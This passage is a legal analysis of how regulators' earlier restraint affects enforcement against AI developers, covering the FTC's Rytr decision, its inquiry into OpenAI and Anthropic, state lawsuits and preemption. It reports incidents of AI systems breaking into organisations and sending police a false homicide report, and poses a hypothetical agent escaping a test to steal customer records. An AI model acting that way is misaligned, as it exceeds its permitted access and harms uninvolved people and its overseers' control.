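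None of the promises gives the developer much protection from the order. The developer could ask for a structured dialogue, which the guidelines mention as a form of cooperation, and offer to strengthen its security. The Commission can make such an offer binding and close the matter. But if attackers were already using the stolen weights, the Commission could reasonably decide that a proportionate response had to be fast.

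The developer would be in a better position if it had followed the code throughout and the attackers had used a method nobody anticipated. The Commission would find it hard to prove negligence, and the promise to focus on the code would support the developer's case against a fine. The Commission might still restrict the model, because such an order is meant to prevent harm and does not depend on whether the developer was at fault.

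### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. This delay is the ministry's enforcement policy and is not in the act itself, whereas the EU's legislators wrote a one-year delay in fines into their law.

The Korean fines are also far smaller, at most 30 million won (about $20,000). They apply to companies that fail to tell users about certain uses of AI, fail to appoint a required local representative, or disobey an order to stop or correct a violation. The ministry can still issue orders during the grace period, but a company that ignores one does not immediately risk a fine. For a large developer, the effect on its reputation would probably matter more than the money.

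The words "at least" give companies a minimum period of protection but no end date. If the ministry fined a company within the first year, the company could cite South Korea's General Act on Public Administration, which protects people's reasonable trust in what agencies do unless doing so would seriously harm the public interest or other people. A company fined after that would need some further assurance to rely on.

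The same Korean law goes further than US law on unused powers. An agency may not use a power if it has had opportunities to do so but has waited so long that people have good reason to believe it never will. The same exception for serious harm applies. Companies would struggle to invoke this rule against the AI fines while the ministry keeps describing its restraint as temporary.

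## Whether earlier restraint limits the FTC against frontier AI developers

Congress has not passed a law like the EU's AI Act, so the FTC would have to act against a frontier developer mainly under Section 5. From 2024 to mid-2026, the agency's current leaders gave AI companies several reasons to expect leniency. In autumn 2026, they confirmed they were investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The earlier restraint does not prevent the FTC from bringing a case, although a developer could draw some support from the agency's reasoning about Rytr, an AI writing tool.

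### The Rytr case

Rytr uses generative AI to draft text for more than 40 purposes. In April 2021 it added a tool for drafting customer reviews. A user entered keywords or a product name, chose a tone, and received up to three drafts. The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details unrelated to anything the user had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if the user posted them. It counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. In December 2024 the FTC approved a consent order that banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews. The order was due to last 20 years.

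The FTC had accused Rytr of deception and unfairness. Its deception charge used a theory called means and instrumentalities, under which a company that gives others the means to deceive the public is itself liable. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented when the FTC first proposed the settlement, and their statements appear in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). Ferguson objected to the deception charge, arguing that if a tool broke the law merely because someone might use it to lie, the FTC could also pursue the makers of pencils and printers.

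Holyoak wrote the dissent on unfairness, which Ferguson joined. She thought the complaint failed the three-part test that Congress adopted in 1994. In her view, the FTC had not shown a likely injury, because it had not found any Rytr draft that someone had posted. It had assumed that users copied the drafts without checking them.

She also thought the FTC had ignored the tool's benefits. A dog owner reviewing a shampoo, for example, might see a draft that mentioned shedding, realise that the dog had been shedding more, and write a more useful review.

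Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review its orders and seek to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to check that investigations begun under the previous administration did not advance theories with the same effect, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners who took part, both voted to set the order aside, and Rytr agreed to the decision.

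The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the reasoning of the two dissents. The commissioners concluded that the complaint's unfairness claim failed at the first step because it did not show that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to. They thought the claim also failed on benefits, since the FTC itself had described a tool that produced detailed reviews quickly and with little effort. They added that consumers gain from new tools even though almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses.

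On deception, the commissioners listed three situations in which a supplier may be liable for what its customers do: it supplied deceptive marketing material, it supplied an inherently deceptive product, or it knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the product to violate Section 5. Rytr fitted none of these. The commissioners wrote that there were "at least" three such situations, so their list does not rule out others.

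*FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), by the law firm Parker Poe, described the commissioners as trying to limit the FTC's enforcement authority by ruling out theories that depend on speculative misuse. That may well have been their aim, but two commissioners cannot rule out a theory for their successors. The commissioners also promised that the FTC would continue to act against companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

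Still, the commissioners did more than set priorities when they decided that Rytr had not violated Section 5. A later commission that wanted to sue over a similar tool would have to explain why that analysis was wrong. If they had said only that the order was a poor use of the agency's time, a later commission could have revived the theory without contradicting them.

### The proposed statement on accuracy

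On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that manipulate their systems' answers. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered the agency to produce a statement as part of an effort to challenge state AI laws.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows. The FTC reasons that consumers therefore expect this, and that a company deceives them if it secretly designs its system to pursue some other goal. Its example is a developer that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices". A company could avoid liability by disclosing what it was doing, but a sentence buried in its terms of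 service would not be enough.

This would expand the usual theory of deception, which starts from what a particular company told its customers. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, objected in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the agency had inferred a single promise from a whole industry's marketing. He considered slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" puffery, or exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. He argued that under the FTC's 1983 deception statement, the agency needs evidence such as surveys to find a less obvious promise in such language.

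The FTC also showed some restraint in the proposal. In a footnote, it distinguished deliberate steering from hallucinations, which are false outputs caused by the limits of the technology. It does not think hallucinations "in and of themselves" raise Section 5 issues, but a company could still deceive consumers by misstating how likely they are (Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026). In another footnote, the FTC exempted limits developers impose for cybersecurity, and it took no position on unfairness.

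The FTC appears not to have adopted a final version of the statement by early November 2026. Comments closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* later reported that the agency had given no date for a final version. The lawyer Anthony DiResta still called the statement "proposed" in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a podcast whose transcript was online by late September.

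### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their systems had acted outside test environments. These included the two that had concerned the European Commission, an OpenAI system's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's intrusion into three organisations. Anthropic later revealed that one of its models had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide in July, as the news site Infobae reported.

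Ferguson had previously urged regulators to give the AI industry room to develop. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he instead emphasised the industry's responsibility. According to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he said he would resist describing agents as things that "break loose" with wills of their own, and suggested that the developers who instruct them should be liable for the harm the agents cause. He claimed that reviews of the systems' records showed them carrying out instructions. He also suggested that the FTC could act against AI developers using its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

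On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, as well as METR, a research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to examine their safety incidents. *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called this the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. Ferguson had begun the inquiry some weeks earlier. According to the French trade publication ChannelNews, Reuters reported that the agency's concerns predated the Hugging Face attack but became more urgent after it.

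A senior FTC official tried to reassure the industry, telling the *New York Post* that the United States had to win the race to superintelligence, that nothing in the inquiry should get in the way, and that the FTC was not telling the companies to stop.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, compulsory requests for evidence similar to subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026). The agency's spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

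On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. The same day, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public and warned investors that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models. By 4 November the FTC had not announced a case against either company, according to Infobae.

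The FTC's earlier restraint gives the companies little argument against its demands for information. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court accepted that an agency can investigate just because it wants assurance that companies are obeying the law. The FTC can therefore ask about an incident without first deciding whether the Rytr reasoning would prevent it from winning a case.

### Ranking the signals

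The table ranks the FTC's signals of restraint by how much they would help a developer in a legal dispute.

| Rank | Signal | Legal effect | Use to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision to set aside the Rytr order, December 2025 | Ended Rytr's duties under the order | Can quote the FTC's reading of Section 5 |
| 2 | Proposed policy statement, July 2026 | None while it remains a proposal | Can quote the passage on hallucinations as the FTC's provisional view |
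| 3 | White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Tells the FTC what to review but cannot amend Section 5 | Can ask the FTC to drop a case, but has little to use in court |
| 4 | Ferguson's dissent, September 2024 | None, because he was in the minority | Can quote arguments that the FTC later adopted |
| 5 | Official's remark, September 2026 | None | Can show that the FTC did not demand a halt to development |

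The FTC made the Rytr decision through a formal order and explained its legal reasoning. If the agency brought a case against a developer through its own administrative process, the developer could demand an explanation for any departure from that reasoning. The reasoning would carry less weight in federal court because judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

The proposed statement would remain weak even if the FTC adopted it. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls the decision to seek comments on a policy statement "curious", but those comments would not make the statement a legislative rule. To create binding rules on deceptive practices, the FTC must follow a slower procedure that includes informal hearings, as Sayyed pointed out.

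The White House has the most practical influence over FTC enforcement. The FTC cited the AI Action Plan when it released Rytr from its order, and Ferguson now co-chairs the President's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. In October the task force told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix the problems. The administration's position had already begun to change, so a developer would be taking a risk by relying on its earlier enthusiasm for AI.

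### A case about an agent that breaks in

Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills and carelessly leaves an internet connection open. The agent breaks into a software company and copies the personal records of 50,000 customers. The developer had made no public promises about its tests, so the FTC accuses it of an unfair practice.

The FTC would argue that exposing the records caused substantial injury. The customers could not have avoided it, because they had no dealings with the developer and did not know about the test. The developer might answer that testing hacking skills makes AI safer, but the FTC could compare the injury with the cost of closing the connection. In the 1984 tractor case, the FTC similarly asked what a warning to farmers would have cost, rather than whether tractors were useful.

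The developer could cite the Rytr case to argue that almost all tools have both lawful and unlawful uses, so the FTC should not condemn an agent for what it might do. The FTC would reply that Rytr had given a tool to customers, and nobody had shown what they did with it. Here the developer ran the agent itself, and the agent had already broken into another company's system.

The developer could also argue that the FTC hasn't shown consumer injury. If the agent read only technical files and no personal records, the FTC might struggle to show that the agent injured any consumers. The software company would have had to pay to investigate and repair its systems, but the unfairness test refers to consumers. The FTC sometimes treats small businesses as consumers, but it would find it harder to treat a large technology company as one. The developer could then cite Rytr, where the FTC itself insisted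 on facts showing actual or likely injury.

The passage on hallucinations helps the developer less. The developer could compare the break-in to a hallucination, since both can result from technology that its makers do not fully control. The FTC would reply that the passage concerns incorrect answers and that the proposal took no position on unfairness. The software company's customers also had not chosen to use the system, unlike a person who receives a false answer from it.

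Ferguson's remarks would support the FTC's case if the records showed the agent had followed its instructions. If the agent had gone well beyond them, the FTC could still argue that the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions, because a practice can be unfair even if nobody intended the harm. This could make Section 5 more useful than the main federal hacking law, which requires intentional access. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents.

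The Rytr case would matter more if a customer had told the agent to break in. The developer could then argue, as Rytr could, that it had supplied a tool with many lawful uses. The FTC would have stronger evidence than it had against Rytr, because it could show an actual injury. But it would still have to explain why the developer was responsible for the customer's choice, perhaps by showing that the developer had known about the attack or ignored repeated warnings.

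A developer might also argue that the FTC had never used Section 5 this way before. That would be weak evidence that the FTC lacks the authority, because agents capable of such attacks are new and it has had few chances to act. The FTC has also long used its unfairness power against companies with poor data security, including Wyndham, after outside hackers stole its customers' data.

### A case about false claims

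A deception case would be easier to reconcile with the FTC's earlier restraint. The FTC's complaint against Rytr did not accuse the company itself of making any misleading statement. When the agency dropped that case, it cited its action against DoNotPay, which had claimed that its AI could replace a lawyer, as an example of the cases it would continue to bring.

The FTC would have to show that a developer's claim about its safeguards met the 1983 test for deception, but not that the developer intended to deceive. The table lists three hypothetical claims made by a developer before one of its agents escapes from a test.

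| Developer's claim | What the developer could argue | How the FTC could reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety comes first" | This is puffery, and no consumer would treat it as a specific promise | Surveys show that consumers understood it as a promise about testing |
| "We test our agents without internet access" | The connection was accidental | The claim was false, whatever the developer intended |
| "Our agents almost never exceed their instructions" | Such errors resemble hallucinations, which do not alone violate Section 5 | The same passage treats misstating the likelihood of errors as potentially deceptive |

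The first claim would be the hardest for the FTC to challenge. Sayyed's criticism of the proposed statement would also apply, because the agency would have to infer a specific promise from a slogan. The second claim is precise enough to check against the developer's records.

The third claim requires evidence about frequency. If the developer had said its agents exceeded their instructions in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, but its own tests had found a rate of one in 200, the passage on hallucinations would support the FTC's case. A single escape would not make the claim false if the developer had reported the rate of one in 200.

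The developer could also dispute whether its claim mattered to consumers. A person who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care how the company tests its hacking agents. A business that lets the company's agents work in its computer systems probably would care, because a failure in testing suggests that the agents might also cause damage there. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, which would help it with the second and third examples.

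The investigation seems to have prepared the FTC to bring a deception case as well as an unfairness case. The agency requested both marketing materials and incident records, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. A developer that promptly disclosed an incident would be in a better position than one that kept advertising a safeguard after learning it had failed.

### Orders, fines and fair notice

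The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first violation of Section 5. It can obtain an order requiring the company to stop and to take measures to prevent further violations. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the FTC can no longer use Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to make the company give up money.

The FTC's other ways of obtaining money have conditions. It can seek penalties if a company knowingly breaks one of its rules, such as the children's privacy rule, or if the company knew that the FTC had already found the same practice unlawful in a contested case against someone else. An ordinary consent order like Rytr's does not count as such a finding. Under Section 19 of the act, the agency can win compensation for consumers after it obtains a final order, but only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

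These limits make fair notice less important. An order to stop leaving an agent connected to the internet would govern the developer's future conduct, and the developer would know what the FTC required. The developer could not defeat the order merely by showing that it had previously misunderstood the law. In most cases where the FTC could obtain money, Congress has already made the company's knowledge part of the test.

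Suppose a developer pays nothing for the break-in but agrees in a 2027 settlement to isolate its tests for 20 years. In 2029 it leaves a connection open for 100 days. The FTC can then seek a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each day, or more than $5 million in total. The developer cannot claim that it lacked notice, because it agreed to the requirement in the settlement.

The penalties can become much larger when a company violates an order in many different ways. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over violations of a 2012 privacy order that had not imposed a fine. A first order can therefore expose a developer to large penalties later, even if it requires no payment at the time. It can also require changes to the product, as in 2021, when the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models that it had trained on users' photos.

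### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no real way to force companies to comply, according to ChannelNews.

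Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the privacy association IAPP, argued that the FTC can enforce such commitments. This is partly right. A company does not violate Section 5 merely by breaking a promise to the President, but it may deceive consumers if it falsely tells them that it follows the accord. The FTC brought similar cases under Privacy Shield, a voluntary framework for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States, against companies that falsely claimed to take part.

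A promise to appoint an external auditor would be fairly easy to enforce in this way. If a developer advertised independent audits but had never hired an auditor, the FTC could show that the advertising was false. A promise of strong internal controls would be harder to enforce, because the company and the FTC could reasonably disagree about what counts as strong. The agency would also have to connect the promise to consumers. It would have a better case if the company had repeated the commitment in its advertising or customer contracts than if it had only signed it publicly at a White House ceremony.

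The Hugging Face attack happened before the companies signed the accord, so the FTC could not use the accord to show that OpenAI had broken a promise by allowing the attack. The agency would have to find earlier claims about safeguards or argue that the testing itself was unfair. A developer could hardly treat the accord as a promise that the FTC would leave it alone, since the agency confirmed its investigation the next day.

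If the FTC enforced the commitments, it could give companies a reason to make vaguer ones. A developer that promised annual audits and missed one would be easier to sue than a competitor that had promised nothing. The FTC could reduce this problem by also bringing unfairness cases over careless testing, since those cases do not depend on what a company promised. But it would then have to meet the injury standard it applied when it released Rytr from its order.

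## Who can still act when one regulator holds back

The FTC's reasoning in the Rytr case constrains only the FTC. Several regulators often enforce similar laws, and none of them can promise restraint on another's behalf. A company that relies on one regulator's promise may therefore still face a case from a state, a foreign authority or a customer.

### The zero-sugar yogurt

Chobani sells a yogurt labelled "zero sugar" that contains about four grams of allulose per serving. Allulose is a monosaccharide, a simple type of sugar, but it provides few calories and barely affects blood sugar. FDA's regulations allow a "no sugar" claim only if a serving contains less than half a gram of sugars, which they define as "all free mono- and disaccharides (such as glucose, fructose, lactose, and sucrose)".

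In 2020, FDA published guidance saying it would not take action against companies that left allulose out of the sugar totals on the Nutrition Facts panel, pending a rulemaking on the definition. It has not yet carried out that rulemaking.

Jason and Abigail Franco bought the yogurt and sued Chobani under state consumer protection laws. Federal law preempts, or displaces, state food-labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones, but lets states enforce identical ones. The Francos could therefore sue only if allulose was a sugar under FDA's definition. The trial judge treated the 2020 guidance as FDA's reading of that definition, concluded that allulose was not a sugar, and dismissed the case.

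On appeal, the Seventh Circuit asked FDA for its view. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026), the government answered that allulose is a sugar. It said that FDA had assumed this in its guidance and had promised only not to enforce some of the consequences. The guidance also did not mention "no sugar" claims. The government took no position on whether federal law preempted the Francos' suit.

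The court ruled for the Francos on 27 July 2026. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces as *Franco v. Chobani, LLC*, Judge Thomas Kirsch read "all" to include every monosaccharide and treated the sugars in brackets as examples. The guidance could not change this result, because it announced an enforcement policy and did not interpret the regulation. If it had excluded allulose from the definition, it would have contradicted FDA's 2016 statement that companies had to count allulose until a new rule changed that requirement.

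Chobani argued that it had relied on the guidance and on a marketing permit that FDA issued after approving its labels. Kirsch accepted that the company could reasonably have felt safe from federal enforcement. But the federal government's decision not to enforce its own requirements gave Chobani no reason to expect the same from the states, and he thought a sophisticated company should have known that. Chobani might have had a good reliance argument if FDA had sued it, but the Francos had made it no promises.

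The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented legal group, called FDA's brief an about-face and argued that an agency should not permit a label while inviting juries in fifty states to punish it. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Seventh Circuit Reverses Dismissal of Zero Sugar Yogurt Consumer Deception Lawsuit*, also complained about unsettled expectations, but conceded the ruling on the guidance may well be legally correct. The companies' frustration is understandable, but FDA had not reversed its reading of the definition. It said in 2016 that allulose counted, and its 2020 guidance described the leniency as temporary.

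FDA could have protected Chobani by amending the definition to exclude allulose. The Francos would then have been asking for a stricter standard than the federal one, and the statute would have preempted their claims. A promise not to enforce was quicker to issue but left the standard in place for others to use. In February 2026, FDA made a similar promise about "no artificial colors" claims, and the law firm Skadden warned in *FDA's New Enforcement Discretion on 'No Artificial Colors' Claims* (2026) that the promise offered no safe harbour from states or private lawsuits.

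The Francos still have to prove that the label could mislead reasonable consumers, and Chobani plans to raise another preemption argument based on FDA's approval of its labels. Other plaintiffs have already sued over allulose. Mondaq lists six proposed class actions filed between 10 and 19 September against Trader Joe's, Conagra and three other companies. Some challenge statements such as "0g Total Sugars", which are closer than Chobani's claim to what FDA had agreed to tolerate. Two of the six are in California, where judges may disagree with the Seventh Circuit. Its ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, as Morrison Foerster's *Allulose Claims Face Growing Class Action Scrutiny* notes.

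### The Expedia case

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Expedia* (2012), although EU law holds the European Commission more firmly to its own guidelines. The Commission and national authorities both enforce EU competition law. In a 2001 notice, the Commission said it would generally not treat an agreement between competitors as significant if their combined market share was 10% or less, unless the agreement contained serious restrictions such as price fixing.

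The French competition authority fined the travel company Expedia €500,000 over a joint venture with SNCF, the state railway, to sell travel online. Expedia argued that the partners' market share was below the threshold in the Commission's notice. A French court asked whether a national authority could punish an agreement that the notice covered.

The Court of Justice said that a national authority could still act, since it could consider the threshold in the Commission's notice but did not have to follow it. Publishing the notice limited the Commission's own discretion, but the notice stated that it did not bind national authorities or courts. The Commission had also published it in the part of the EU's Official Journal reserved for information and recommendations, rather than the part for binding laws.

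If the AI Office holds back, no national authority can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in its place. National authorities can still apply other laws to the same developer, including data protection law.

### State attorneys general and OpenAI

In the United States, each state has its own consumer protection law, which its attorney general can usually enforce without asking the FTC. On 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands for evidence to OpenAI and Anthropic, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that each sued in their own state's courts and did not wait for federal AI rules.

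The states claim that OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot encouraged some of them to harm themselves or others. They also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community. They want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), citing Reuters, they also want courts to forbid OpenAI to build self-improving AI unless the company can make sure that it will act in line with human values. No federal regulator had publicly asked for anything so far-reaching.

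The complaints also mention cybersecurity incidents involving AI, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for younger users. The states have not yet proved their allegations.

The FTC's restraint could influence these cases indirectly. Many state consumer protection laws, including Arizona's and Montana's, require or allow judges to consider how the FTC interprets Section 5, so OpenAI could cite the Rytr decision in those states' courts. The decision would help OpenAI only a little, because the states accuse the company of making misleading claims itself, which the FTC still treats as unlawful.

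Some states go further and exempt conduct that a federal regulator has specifically authorised. In *Price v. Philip Morris* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court threw out a $10.1 billion judgment over "light" cigarettes because it found that the FTC had authorised the term through consent orders with other tobacco companies. A developer would need similar authorisation from the FTC to use this exemption, and a statement that the agency will not pursue a practice does not necessarily authorise it.

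### State laws on frontier AI

California and New York have also passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer can break the law by failing to follow its own framework, so the state can enforce the developer's promises even if the FTC ignores them. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

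| Who can act | Law | Start date | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state's attorney general | State consumer protection and nuisance law | Already in force | Penalties, damages and court orders, depending on the state |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's attorney general | RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
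| People harmed by a model | Negligence, product liability, wrongful death and consumer protection law | Already in force | Mainly damages |

The penalties in the two frontier laws are small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. An attorney general may gain more from the information these laws require, because a published framework or an incident report can supply evidence for a consumer protection case.

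Private plaintiffs cannot sue under Section 5, but they can use state law. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge as 8 states allege ChatGPT harms* (2026). Private suits work best for people who have suffered a serious and identifiable injury. A company that had to repair its systems after an AI agent broke in would find it harder to sue for negligence, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Private plaintiffs have almost no grounds to sue over careless testing that has not yet hurt anyone, so public enforcers matter most in those cases.

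### When federal restraint can block the states

Federal restraint can stop the states from acting if it preempts their laws. Congress can preempt state law expressly, as it did for food labels. A court can also find implied preemption when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose.

A federal choice to leave companies alone sometimes blocks lawsuits against them under local law. A 1984 federal regulation, issued as a legislative rule rather than a policy statement, deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints while they phased in new safety equipment. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a driver could not sue Honda under local law for failing to install an airbag, because her claim would have taken away that choice.

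A federal agency that merely declines to regulate does not necessarily stop states from acting. After studying the matter, the US Coast Guard decided in 1990 not to require propeller guards on motorboats. Rex Sprietsma later sued an engine maker under state law after a propeller killed his wife. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed because the Coast Guard had not decided that states should also forgo such a requirement.

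The Court applied this idea to the FTC in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), in which smokers in Maine sued over "light" cigarettes. The company argued that the FTC had tolerated such descriptions for decades. The Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law did not preempt the suit, and noted that an agency does not approve a practice just by failing to enforce the law against it.

### What the White House asked of the FTC

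President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and is meant to stop states from imposing stricter rules. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state ones.

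The order gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published only its July proposal, sixteen weeks after the deadline. The preemption argument in that proposal has three steps:

1. A company deceives consumers if it secretly steers its AI system's answers away from accuracy.
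2. The company still deceives them if it steers the answers to comply with a state law.
3. A state law that requires this steering conflicts with Section 5, and federal law therefore preempts it to the extent of the conflict.

The proposal singles out Colorado's law on AI discrimination. It concedes that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt state law", so its argument for preemption depends entirely on an implied conflict.

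### Objections to the FTC's argument

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, disputed the second step in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). It argued that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, so a company does not mislead them by complying. It also argued that only Congress could preempt these state laws, and that the FTC was trying to get around Congress after lawmakers rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation.

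Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) agreed that the FTC lacked the authority to preempt state AI laws, but wrote more about free speech. Developers make choices about what their models say, and the groups compared the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a disclaimer. They also feared that the proposal's vagueness would let officials pressure developers informally. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also treated the proposal as a question of how the First Amendment limits government regulation of AI.

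If the First Amendment prevents the FTC from policing how developers steer their models, Section 5 imposes no duty that could preempt a conflicting state law. But the states would not necessarily benefit, because a developer could also invoke the First Amendment against a state law that dictated its model's answers.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a comment for 21 attorneys general, including Arizona's, who later sued OpenAI. They cited *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can preempt state law only when acting within authority Congress has given it. They also denied that state anti-discrimination laws put companies in an impossible position.

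### Why a policy statement is a weak basis for preemption

Only federal law can displace state law, and a policy statement lacks the force of law. The FTC can describe what it thinks Section 5 requires, but a judge would still have to decide whether that reading is correct and whether the state law conflicts with Section 5.

FDA tried something similar in 2006, when it declared in the introduction to a regulation on drug labels that federal law preempted many state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave this declaration no weight. FDA had not asked for comments on the point, and it had reversed its longstanding view that state lawsuits complemented its own work. The FTC did ask for comments, but courts would still give its view of preemption only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

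The FTC's reasoning also has a gap, because the proposal lets companies avoid liability through clear disclosure. Suppose a state requires a hiring tool to correct for bias against older applicants. The developer can make the correction and tell its customers about it, which would satisfy both the state and the FTC. A state law would conflict with the FTC's proposal only if it required the correction and banned the developer from disclosing it.

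Colorado's law has also become a harder target. In May 2026 the state replaced the original with a narrower law focused on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The FTC's theory fits the main laws on frontier developers even less well. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, not to change their models' output. The eight states suing OpenAI accuse it of deceiving consumers, which Section 5 also forbids.

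Congress could preempt all of these laws by passing a statute, and the executive order asked White House advisers to draft one. The order told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state child safety laws, so the statute might still leave room for parts of the cases against OpenAI. A disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission would threaten SB 53 more directly than the FTC's proposal does, but the commission would first have to show that Congress had given it authority over AI models.

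In the meantime, the proposal could still discourage some companies from complying with state law, as EPIC fears. A company that ignored a state law for this reason would be taking a considerable risk, because the state could seek penalties straight away, which the FTC usually cannot do.
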